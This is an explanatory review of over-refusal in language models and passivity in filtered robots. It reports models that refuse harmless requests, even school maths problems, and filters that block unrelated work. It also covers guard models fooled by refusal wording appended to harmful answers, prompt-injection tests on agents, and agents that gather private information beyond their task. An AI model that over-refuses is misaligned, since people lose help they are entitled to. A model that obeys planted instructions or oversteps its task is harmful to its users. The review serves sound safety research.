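An assistant may also refuse a request because it looks dangerous. This is over-refusal if the assistant could have answered safely. Evasive answers were already a familiar side effect of harmlessness training in 2022. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier attempts to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Some reweighted the signals for the two goals, and one penalized harm using a Lagrange multiplier, the same technique that can leave a robot with a lasting penalty for its early mistakes.

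OpenAI had trained its earlier models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues replaced this with a reward for the response itself. One grader scores how well the response keeps to the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, and another scores how helpful it is. The reward is the product

$$r = h \times s ,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety. A flat refusal has a perfect safety score, but its low helpfulness makes the product low. A response can earn helpfulness by answering the question, or indirectly, by explaining why it cannot and suggesting a safe alternative.

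Rewarding constructive refusals makes the model more careful as well as more useful. Suppose a partial answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness if it stays within the policy, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is $0.6p$. If the only alternative is a flat refusal that scores 0.1, the model does better by attempting an answer whenever $p$ exceeds about 17 per cent, which is a reckless standard. If it can instead write a constructive refusal that scores 0.5, attempting an answer is better only when $p$ exceeds about 83 per cent. But the scheme never scores a violation below zero, so the model's caution depends on how highly the helpfulness grader scores refusals.

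Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT, the model trained with the new method was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise, apart from a small loss of safety on malicious requests about illegal acts. Its helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, was slightly higher for harmless and unclear requests and more than a point higher for malicious ones. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90 per cent of its responses to requests about illegal behaviour as safe, compared with 87 per cent for the old method. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old model's in 30 per cent.

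The large gain on malicious requests may come mostly from better refusals rather than more completed tasks, because the scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to general safety education and 3 to concrete alternatives. The small improvement on harmless requests is more relevant to over-refusal. The production models showed larger gains. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than the older o3 on requests with unclear intent, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

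### Separate rewards for thinking and answering

A request that looks dangerous may turn out to be harmless once the model reasons through what the user could mean. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) examined the written reasoning of four open models on 1,000 harmful requests. The models rarely considered a harmful interpretation in any detail, and when they did, their final answers tended to be less safe. Kim and Kumar conclude that the reasoning often only confirms a decision the model has already made.

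On harmful requests, Kim and Kumar's training method rewards the model's reasoning for exploring harmful content, up to a cap, and rewards its final answer for being safe. A bare refusal can earn nearly the full safety reward, so training on harmful requests alone could teach the model to refuse everything. The method therefore also includes ordinary requests, where only a helpful answer earns reward.

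Applying the sum of the two rewards to the whole response failed. The answers soon became safe, and the model could then increase its reward only by making its reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to ordinary requests and made those answers less helpful. The researchers then stopped updating the model on responses whose answers were already fully safe, but the reasoning became harmless again. The method worked when they applied one reward only to the reasoning and the other only to the answer.

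The resulting model has 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kumar tested how often it withstood attacks and how often it complied with harmless requests that look dangerous, then combined the two rates into one score by taking the square root of the average of their squares. The model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for training on the safety of the answer alone and 0.909 for an earlier model with 7 billion parameters. With this formula, a high rate on one test can offset a low rate on the other, so a model that withstood every attack by refusing every request would still score 0.71. The ranking is informative, but a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer wrong refusals.

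The model also gave safer answers than a version trained on the answer alone when the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On one set of harmful requests, the safety scores were 0.901 and 0.869 respectively. This fits the idea that an assistant relies less on avoiding a subject after practice in examining a dangerous interpretation and then turning back from it. The method may not suit every developer, since it deliberately produces harmful reasoning that they then have to keep from users.

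### How harmless words become warning signs

Assistants can learn to refuse too much without any reward. Developers often train a model directly on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. The fraud makes the request harmful, but training also pairs the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" with a refusal, so the model may learn to treat them as signs of danger.

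To test this, they had another language model remove only the harmful intent from each training request. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally. They started from a version of Llama 3 that others had modified to seldom refuse, and it refused 3.6 per cent of the cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all the cleaned-up requests. When the training also included some ordinary requests, it refused 71 per cent, but only 45 per cent when the wording was far from the original. The model refused more often when the wording was closer to that of a harmful request, even though none of the cleaned-up requests was harmful.

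The usual remedy is to add harmless requests with normal answers to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples with just 248 that they had built from the cleaned-up requests. The table shows how often the same model refused harmless requests, and how often it went along with harmful ones:

| Test | Before safety training | With general examples | With matched examples |
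|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive topics refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Hard borderline requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests accepted | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A model that refuses nearly all school maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety, has lost most of its usefulness. The matched examples restored its maths performance almost completely with about a ninetieth of the data. They helped less on sensitive topics, and the model accepted more harmful requests than with the general examples.

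The effect depended on how the researchers trained the model. When they used reinforcement learning with the general examples, it refused no maths problems but 98.5 per cent of the hard borderline requests. Their test counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, so it may have misjudged some careful answers. Such errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one on maths.

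### Filters around finished assistants

The closest counterpart to a robot's safety filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and intervenes when it detects danger. In 2026 Anthropic put such classifiers around its Claude Fable models. When they intervened on Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. The user then got a weaker answer, much as a robot's fallback policy produces a safe movement that may not serve its task.

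DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports how often this happened in outside tests. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found that Fable 5 fell back to the older model on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in the firm's main index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These rates describe the whole product, including its filter, so they don't show how often the model alone would refuse.

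The next release allows a cleaner comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards intervened on unrelated tasks. The model had finished training, so the loss came from the filter alone, as it did for the robot arm with the bag of sweets. paddo also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable ran on the fallback model. The choice of fallback model therefore affected safety as well as usefulness.

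Anthropic had a reason to accept some false alarms. In the September 2026 system card, the safety report released with a model, Anthropic describes the two models' cyber capabilities as the strongest of any it had released.

The models' own refusals are a separate matter. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates on harmless requests of any recent model. It also reports that, in cybersecurity tests of its coding assistant, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* cites false-refusal rates on sensitive topics from late 2025 of 0.23 per cent for Opus 4.5, 0.13 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

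Those rates are far below the 8 per cent for Fable 5's filter, but the figures come from different models and different questions, so their ratio means little. They do show that a low false-refusal rate in the model does not guarantee a low one in the finished product. A developer who wants to fix over-refusal first has to find out whether the refusals come from the model, which would need retraining, or from the filter, which would need loosening.

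### How far the comparison with robots holds

The failures share a result, a system that avoids errors by avoiding its task, but differ in how they get there:

| | Robot behind a filter | Abstention under the +1, −λ, 0 rule | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill before this training | Often none at the task | Already answers many questions | Already answers most requests |
| Reward for inaction | Usually zero, with no penalties | Zero | Can be close to the full safety reward |
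| How harmless cases get caught | The learner cannot tell dangerous states from safe ones | Easy and hard questions share one decision | Harmless and harmful requests share wording |
| Cost of a bad attempt in training | Possible injury or damage | A wrong answer that no user sees | Harmful text that no user sees |

A pretrained assistant usually loses part of its range, whereas a robot may never have had the skill. Che and colleagues demonstrated the loss by forcing their model to answer. Forcing a passive robot to move would not show a similar loss if the robot had never learned the handover. The coding model is an intermediate case because it could write code but could seldom fix a whole bug. Starting out competent does not protect a learner, as the auction bidders of Kumar and colleagues also show.

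The vanishing gradient affects robots too, since a robot that seldom attempts its task gets little gradient towards doing it better. Che and colleagues have shown that the effect can silence a working language model, but not that it explains passive robots. Many of those robots train without an anchor to an earlier policy, and they choose among continuous movements instead of between two words. The link remains an analogy until someone runs the experiment that the language-model result suggests, which is to train one robot on a mixture of easy and nearly impossible tasks, with a penalty for failure, and see whether it gives up the easy ones too.

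Both fields have direct evidence for the rare-reward explanation, because the algorithm receives equal returns when attempts fail, whether at code repair or at handovers. But rare reward explains little about over-refusal, since a model can earn a safety reward on almost every harmful request by declining. The safety signal explains over-refusal better. In the matched pair of models from Yuan and colleagues, changing that signal changed how helpful the model was within its safety limits. Robots rarely have such a direct incentive to do nothing. Standing still usually benefits a robot only by avoiding a penalty, so the two cases call for different corrections to the reward.

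The refusal triggers resemble what Mani and colleagues saw on Island Navigation. In both studies, caution spread from dangerous cases to harmless ones, and extra information about how the cases differed reduced it. But the Island Navigation learner was responding to penalties, whereas Xue and colleagues produced their strongest effect by having a model imitate refusals, with no reward involved. The similarity is useful for generating ideas, but results from one study are not evidence about the other kind of learner.

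External filters are the closest match to a robot's safety filter, but a robot often learns with its filter in place, whereas Fable's safeguards surrounded a finished model. They could block its useful work but could not have taught it to be passive. Removing them restores the lost performance at once, while a learned habit of refusing remains until someone retrains the model.

The confidence repair is harder to transfer to a robot than to another assistant. It requires the model to attempt everything during training, which does little harm when a bad attempt is a wrong sentence that a program marks and discards. A robot could do the same in simulation, or behind a permissive filter that makes failed attempts harmless, and learn to predict its chance of success while it practises. After training, the designer would decide how confident the robot must be before it acts near a person.

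## When does inaction hide unsafe behaviour?

A robot that rarely acts will rarely hurt anyone, even if it is dangerous whenever it acts, so its low accident rate mostly reflects its inactivity. The danger may appear only after someone retrains the robot or loosens its filter and it starts acting more often.

### Engagement and the violation rate

Suppose a violation can occur only after the policy has engaged, that is, begun to act on the objects of its task. Every attempt with a violation is then also an attempt with engagement, so

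$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \Pr(\text{engaged}) \times \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged}).$$

The overall violation rate equals the engagement rate times the engaged violation rate. A policy that engages in 10 per cent of its attempts and breaks a rule in half of those has an overall rate of 5 per cent. A policy that engages in every attempt and breaks a rule in 8 per cent of them has a higher overall rate, even though it handles objects far more safely.

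*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 200 simulated household tasks for a robot arm, in which this identity holds exactly. For example, the arm must take an object out of crowded tableware without knocking anything over, put an object into a drawer, close a jar before lifting it, or clean a container with a sponge before pouring in food that the arm must never touch. Each task also has four variants, which change only the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects or the room.

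A monitoring program checks the safety rules at every step, using the positions and contacts in the simulator. It never intervenes, even after a violation, so a policy can complete the task while breaking a rule or fail without breaking any. Engagement begins when any part of the arm first touches a task object. If a rule was broken before that contact, the monitor does not count the violation against the policy.

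### Safer handling with more violations

The benchmark tests vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Peng and colleagues tested pi-0.5, pi-0 and SmolVLA as released. They then fine-tuned these three and a fourth model, GR00T N1.6, on 40 successful, violation-free demonstrations per task. Each policy made 600 attempts at the original versions of the tasks.

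The untuned policies looked safe in 78 to 83 per cent of attempts but completed fewer than 2 per cent of their tasks. The arm never touched a task object in half to four-fifths of those safe attempts. For pi-0.5, this was true of 352 of the 466 attempts without a violation. The arm touched a task object in only 248 attempts, and it broke a rule in 134 of them.

| Policy | Engaged | Violations when engaged | Overall violations | Safe success |
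|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5, untuned | 41% | 54% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| pi-0.5, fine-tuned | 84% | 21% | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| pi-0, untuned | 56% | 30% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| pi-0, fine-tuned | 96% | 25% | 23.8% | 27.0% |
| SmolVLA, untuned | 33% | 51% | 16.8% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 89% | 42% | 37.3% | 7.5% |

Fine-tuning doubled how often pi-0.5 engaged and cut its violation rate when engaged by more than half, so its overall violation rate barely changed. If pi-0.5 had handled objects more safely but engaged no more often, the overall rate would have fallen to about 9 per cent. If it had engaged more often but handled objects no more safely, the rate would have risen to about 45 per cent. For pi-0 and SmolVLA the overall rate did rise, although both broke fewer rules once engaged. The untuned versions accomplished almost nothing, but a tester who compared only overall violation rates would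 have preferred them.

The engaged violation rate can also mislead, because fine-tuning changed which tasks the policies engaged in. No policy broke a rule in the crowded-tableware tasks, where pi-0.5 engaged in 30 attempts before fine-tuning and 145 after. Without those tasks, its engaged violation rate still fell from 61 to 29 per cent, but SmolVLA's fell only from 61 to 58 per cent. On the sponge tasks the rate rose, from 27 to 41 per cent for pi-0 and from 14 to 51 per cent for SmolVLA. It is therefore safer to compare policies one kind of task at a time.

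On the drawer tasks, fine-tuning raised pi-0.5's engagement from 18 to 99 per cent, but the model completed none of its 105 attempts. Although its violation rate when engaged fell from 73 to 30 per cent, its overall violation rate rose from 13 to 30 per cent because it engaged so much more often. Eight demonstrations per task were enough to raise engagement to 98 per cent, and adding more did not reliably produce successes.

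A policy can also look safer because an unfamiliar scene makes it passive. When Peng and colleagues moved the objects in the jar tasks, the fine-tuned pi-0.5 engaged in 40 of 78 attempts instead of 77. Its violations fell slightly, from 30 to 27, but its violation rate among engaged attempts rose from 39 to 67 per cent, and its safe successes fell from 21 to none.

Peng and colleagues use safe success as a main measure because neither an idle policy nor a reckless one can score well on it. Counting every success would include unsafe ones, since 6 to 21 per cent of the fine-tuned policies' successes involved a violation. Safe success also needs a breakdown by task, as 132 of pi-0.5's 179 safe successes came from the crowded-tableware tasks. Engagement is easy to achieve, since an arm that touches a cup and then freezes has engaged. A policy that engages only with easy objects will also have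 a low engaged violation rate.

Violation rates in simulation also did not reliably predict those on a physical arm. Across twelve matched conditions, safe success in simulation correlated strongly with safe success on the real robot (0.88), but the correlation for violations was only 0.09. With a recoloured target or moved objects, the fine-tuned pi-0.5 broke a rule in 17 of 30 physical attempts at a crowded-tableware task and in none of the 30 simulated ones. The physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person, rather than the monitor, scored the physical attempts.

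### When a shield turns accidents into unfinished tasks

A filter can lower the violation rate without making the robot any more useful. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a shield to robot policies after training. The shield predicts where the gripper and any carried object will be over the next five actions, and executes only the actions before the first one predicted to bring either within 6.67 centimetres of an obstacle. If the first action would already come too close, the arm retreats a little and the shield checks again.

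They tested the shield on a version of pi-0.5 that others had fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations, and compared it with VLSA, an earlier filter that uses a control barrier function. The table covers 900 simulated attempts with each set-up and, separately, the 150 at the hardest level of the hand-object avoidance tasks. The last column is 100 per cent minus the other two.

| Tasks and filter | Violations | Safe success | Neither |
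|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, no filter | 52.6% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| All tasks, VLSA | 37.7% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| All tasks, CarryOn's shield | 6.1% | 25.6% | 68.3% |
| Hardest hand-object level, no filter | 80.7% | 14.7% | 4.7% |
| Hardest hand-object level, VLSA | 54.0% | 29.3% | 16.7% |
| Hardest hand-object level, CarryOn's shield | 3.3% | 16.0% | 80.7% |

The shield removed almost nine-tenths of the violations, but nearly all the attempts it made safe ended without the task being done. In some of those attempts, the arm may have tried and failed harmlessly, or retreated until time ran out, so the 68.3 per cent does not measure passivity. At the hardest level, the more permissive VLSA produced almost twice as many safe successes as CarryOn's shield, but also sixteen times as many violations.

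Shielding sometimes helped the policy finish the task safely. With the original pi-0.5, without the safety fine-tuning, the same shield cut violations from 71.1 to 22.7 per cent and raised safe success from 6.7 to 14.6 per cent. When a physical arm had to move a carrot past an obstacle, the unshielded policy never finished without contact in 20 attempts, but with the shield it finished without contact every time.

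The tasks may have gone unfinished partly because blocking a bad movement does not supply a good one. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that interventions also push a robot into states its demonstrations did not cover, from which its policy may be unable to continue. Wang and colleagues address a related problem, a robot that has lost its grip, by adding recovery skills to their system. In a separate test that moved a grasped object by 12 centimetres, the policy alone completed 13 per cent of 200 attempts. Adding a recovery skill, revising it twice and retrying the failed attempts raised the total to 80 per cent.

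### What the policy does without its filter

A violation rate measured behind a filter describes the policy and the filter together. The most direct way to find out about the policy is to switch the filter off, preferably in simulation. In the obstacle course of Yang and colleagues, where a policy trained behind a filter had come to depend on it, a safety reward during training removed most of that dependence:

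| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a safety filter did worse, once the filter was removed, than a policy trained with no safety measures at all. The unprotected learner had at least experienced collisions and the penalties for them. The safety reward, a form of intervention penalty, accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the unfiltered tests. Adding the filter to this reward during training raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in 1,000 test environments. The difference was larger when random disturbances affected the robot's movement, with success rates of 91.7 per cent for the policy trained with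 both and 87.6 per cent for the policy trained with the reward alone.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar effect in a two-player version of the video game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off its opponent. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield works out which of the next turns are too risky and blocks them. Some shields also gave the learner a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. After training, each policy played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 without one.

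| Training | Wins with shield | Wins without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 919 | 776 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 925 | 741 |

The four policies look interchangeable with the shield on, but the best wins 172 more games than the worst when it is off. Könighofer and colleagues explain that the shield hides the bad results of the actions it blocks, so those actions can remain part of the final policy.

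The penalties closed less than half of the gap in Snake, whereas the safety reward closed nearly all of it in the obstacle course. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that their penalties were hard to learn from because the penalized actions might lead to a collision several moves later. Yang and colleagues' reward instead depended on how far each proposed movement was from a safe one. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

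*Turning Safety into Competence* takes the opposite approach and keeps the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to work with it and avoid needless corrections. If the filter will always be present, performance without it matters less. But a filter can fail, for example when a camera breaks or the model behind it is wrong. Suppose one policy makes 500 unsafe proposals in 10,000 steps and another makes one. With a perfect filter, both have a violation rate of zero. If the filter stops working for 100 steps, the first policy will make about five unsafe moves on average, and the second about 0.01.

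### Why intervention counts matter

Publishing how often the filter intervened would distinguish these two policies without exposing anyone to either. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports this rate. In one test, a filter reduced the failure rate of a policy that imitated safe demonstrations from 44 to 15 per cent. Safe success rose only from 52 to 57 per cent, while unfinished attempts rose from 4 to 28 per cent. The filter's intervention rate was 37.6 per cent, so the result depended heavily on the filter.

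A passive policy can have a low intervention count, since an arm that never moves gives the filter nothing to correct. It can also pass a test with the filter switched off. A high count may be due more to a conservative filter, which also corrects harmless proposals, than to unsafe proposals from the policy. The count is most informative when it covers only engaged attempts and is reported with the rates of engagement and safe success.

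A tester can also record near misses. Gadipudi and colleagues ran each trained policy 100 times without the filter and measured at every step how far its actions fell short of the filter's safety condition. This can reveal a policy that avoided collisions only by luck, but not what a motionless robot would do if it started doing the task. To find that out, the tester may also have to start some attempts partway through the task, with the object already in the gripper.

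### Refusals and failures that count as safety

An automatic judge can mistake a response worded like a refusal for a real refusal. Many developers use guard models, which classify an assistant's responses as harmful or harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train these guards. In one, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "unharmful", and in the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful".

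A guard trained on these data can learn to treat refusal wording as evidence of safety. Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to responses that people had labelled harmful, leaving the harmful content unchanged. Some guards then changed their verdict to harmless. Adding unrelated sentences had much less effect on the guards trained on the two datasets. Guards trained on a wider variety of safe responses were far less susceptible to the added refusals.

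The researchers then suppressed a small number of internal components in seven guards, without retraining them. On one test set, the average share of harmful responses that the guards missed because of the added wording fell from 16.39 to 3.44 per cent, and the guards could still recognise real refusals almost as well as before. A developer who scored an assistant with a susceptible guard would count some harmful answers as refusals. If a training method meant to reduce over-refusal took its safety score from such a guard, it could reward those answers.

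Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also look safe because they are incompetent. For example, an agent that cannot operate a web form will not submit a harmful one. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that agents trained to resist attacks failed at the first step on 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the original models. On a test that contained only attacks, these failures could look like resistance.

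An identity much like the one for robots applies here. Suppose attacks succeed only on tasks that the agent is able to do. One agent can do 20 per cent of the tasks and carries out the attack in 5 per cent of all tasks, while another can do 90 per cent and carries out the attack in 9 per cent. The first has the lower overall attack rate, but it carries out a quarter of the attacks it is capable of, while the second carries out only a tenth.

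*Harness Matters* (2026) distinguishes security from lack of capability by pairing each attack with a harmless task of the same structure. If the attack is meant to make a web agent post a biased statement on a forum, the paired task is to post a positive statement on the same page. If the agent fails at the attack but completes the harmless task, the benchmark counts the failure as security. If it fails at both, the benchmark counts the result as a lack of capability. The pairing doubles the number of tests, and a single failure at the harmless task could still be bad luck.

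Many benchmarks have no such control. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour as "safety-only". *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) warns against treating any single score as a measure of an agent's safety, because some benchmarks test how a model judges recorded actions, while others test whether it follows planted instructions or carries out harmful tasks.

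Greater capability does not guarantee safety either. *LiveClawBench* (2026) gives credit for completing a task and deducts points for violations, so an idle agent earns nothing. The most capable model in its main tests scored 51.3 out of 100 on the safety tasks, below the best score of 59.5. Capable agents often caused harm by doing more than the task needed, such as gathering private information. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 12 safety tasks.

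### When stopping causes the harm

All these measures treat an inactive system as harmless, which is not always true. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. If $e$ is the engagement rate, $v_E$ the violation rate with engagement and $v_N$ the rate without it, the overall rate is

$$v = e\,v_E + (1-e)\,v_N .$$

The simpler identity assumes that $v_N$ is zero. Suppose a household robot should take a pan off a lit stove. Lifting the pan causes a burn in 10 per cent of attempts, and leaving it there causes an equally serious fire in 20 per cent of cases. Doing nothing is twice as dangerous as acting, but a monitor that checks only what the robot touches would report no violations if the robot stayed idle.

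Könighofer and colleagues limit their method to settings where the system can safely wait, because the shield may not finish its calculation before the next decision is due. Delay was a disadvantage even in Snake, where a strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first. There is little direct evidence on whether stopping causes harm, and losing a game is only weak evidence that it could cause injury.

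A monitor can detect an omission only if the safety rule covers it. Under Peng and colleagues' rule for jars, a jar must stay down until it is closed. A robot that never touches the jar satisfies this rule, but it would break a stronger one that also required it to close the jar eventually. Peng and colleagues leave out such rules because there is no definite moment at which the monitor could record a violation. A deadline would provide that moment. For example, a robot required to close a valve within ten seconds breaks the rule if the valve is still open when the time runs out. Könighofer and colleagues note that shields can in general enforce requirements with such time limits.

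Software agents need similar rules. *Kaer* (2026) finds that a defence that checks only the steps an agent performs can miss attacks that make the agent skip a step or end a task early.

### When inaction is the right response

Punishing all inaction would create the opposite problem, because some tasks should not be completed. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents ordinary requests that would cause harm if carried out carelessly. An agent passes by completing the task safely or by stopping to ask the user before it has done any damage. It must avoid violations in all five attempts at a task, since one serious mistake can outweigh several good results. Passing is deliberately easy because the benchmark is mainly meant to measure how often agents cause harm. An agent that asked for help every time would pass every task, so the score needs to appear alongside the share of tasks the agent completed.

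*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, separates justified stopping from failure. Its designers decide before the test whether each task can be completed safely with the agent's permissions and tools, so a task doesn't count as impossible just because a weak agent fails to find a solution. An agent that stops without causing harm is labelled "incomplete" if a safe solution exists, while stopping when none exists has a separate label. The labels don't show whether the agent stopped because of careful reasoning, a reflexive refusal or an unrelated obstacle.

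Wang and colleagues demonstrate a justified refusal on a physical robot. A user who had told the robot they were vegetarian asked it to serve lunch from a covered pan. The robot's memory listed a carrot in the pan, but when the robot lifted the lid it found meat. It corrected its memory and declined to serve the food. A test that counted only completed tasks would record this as a failure. In a second run the pan did contain a carrot, and the robot served it, steering around an obstacle and picking the carrot up again after an operator made it fall. The robot could evidently do the task, so incompetence is unlikely to explain its refusal, although one run of each kind cannot show how reliably it tells the two situations apart.
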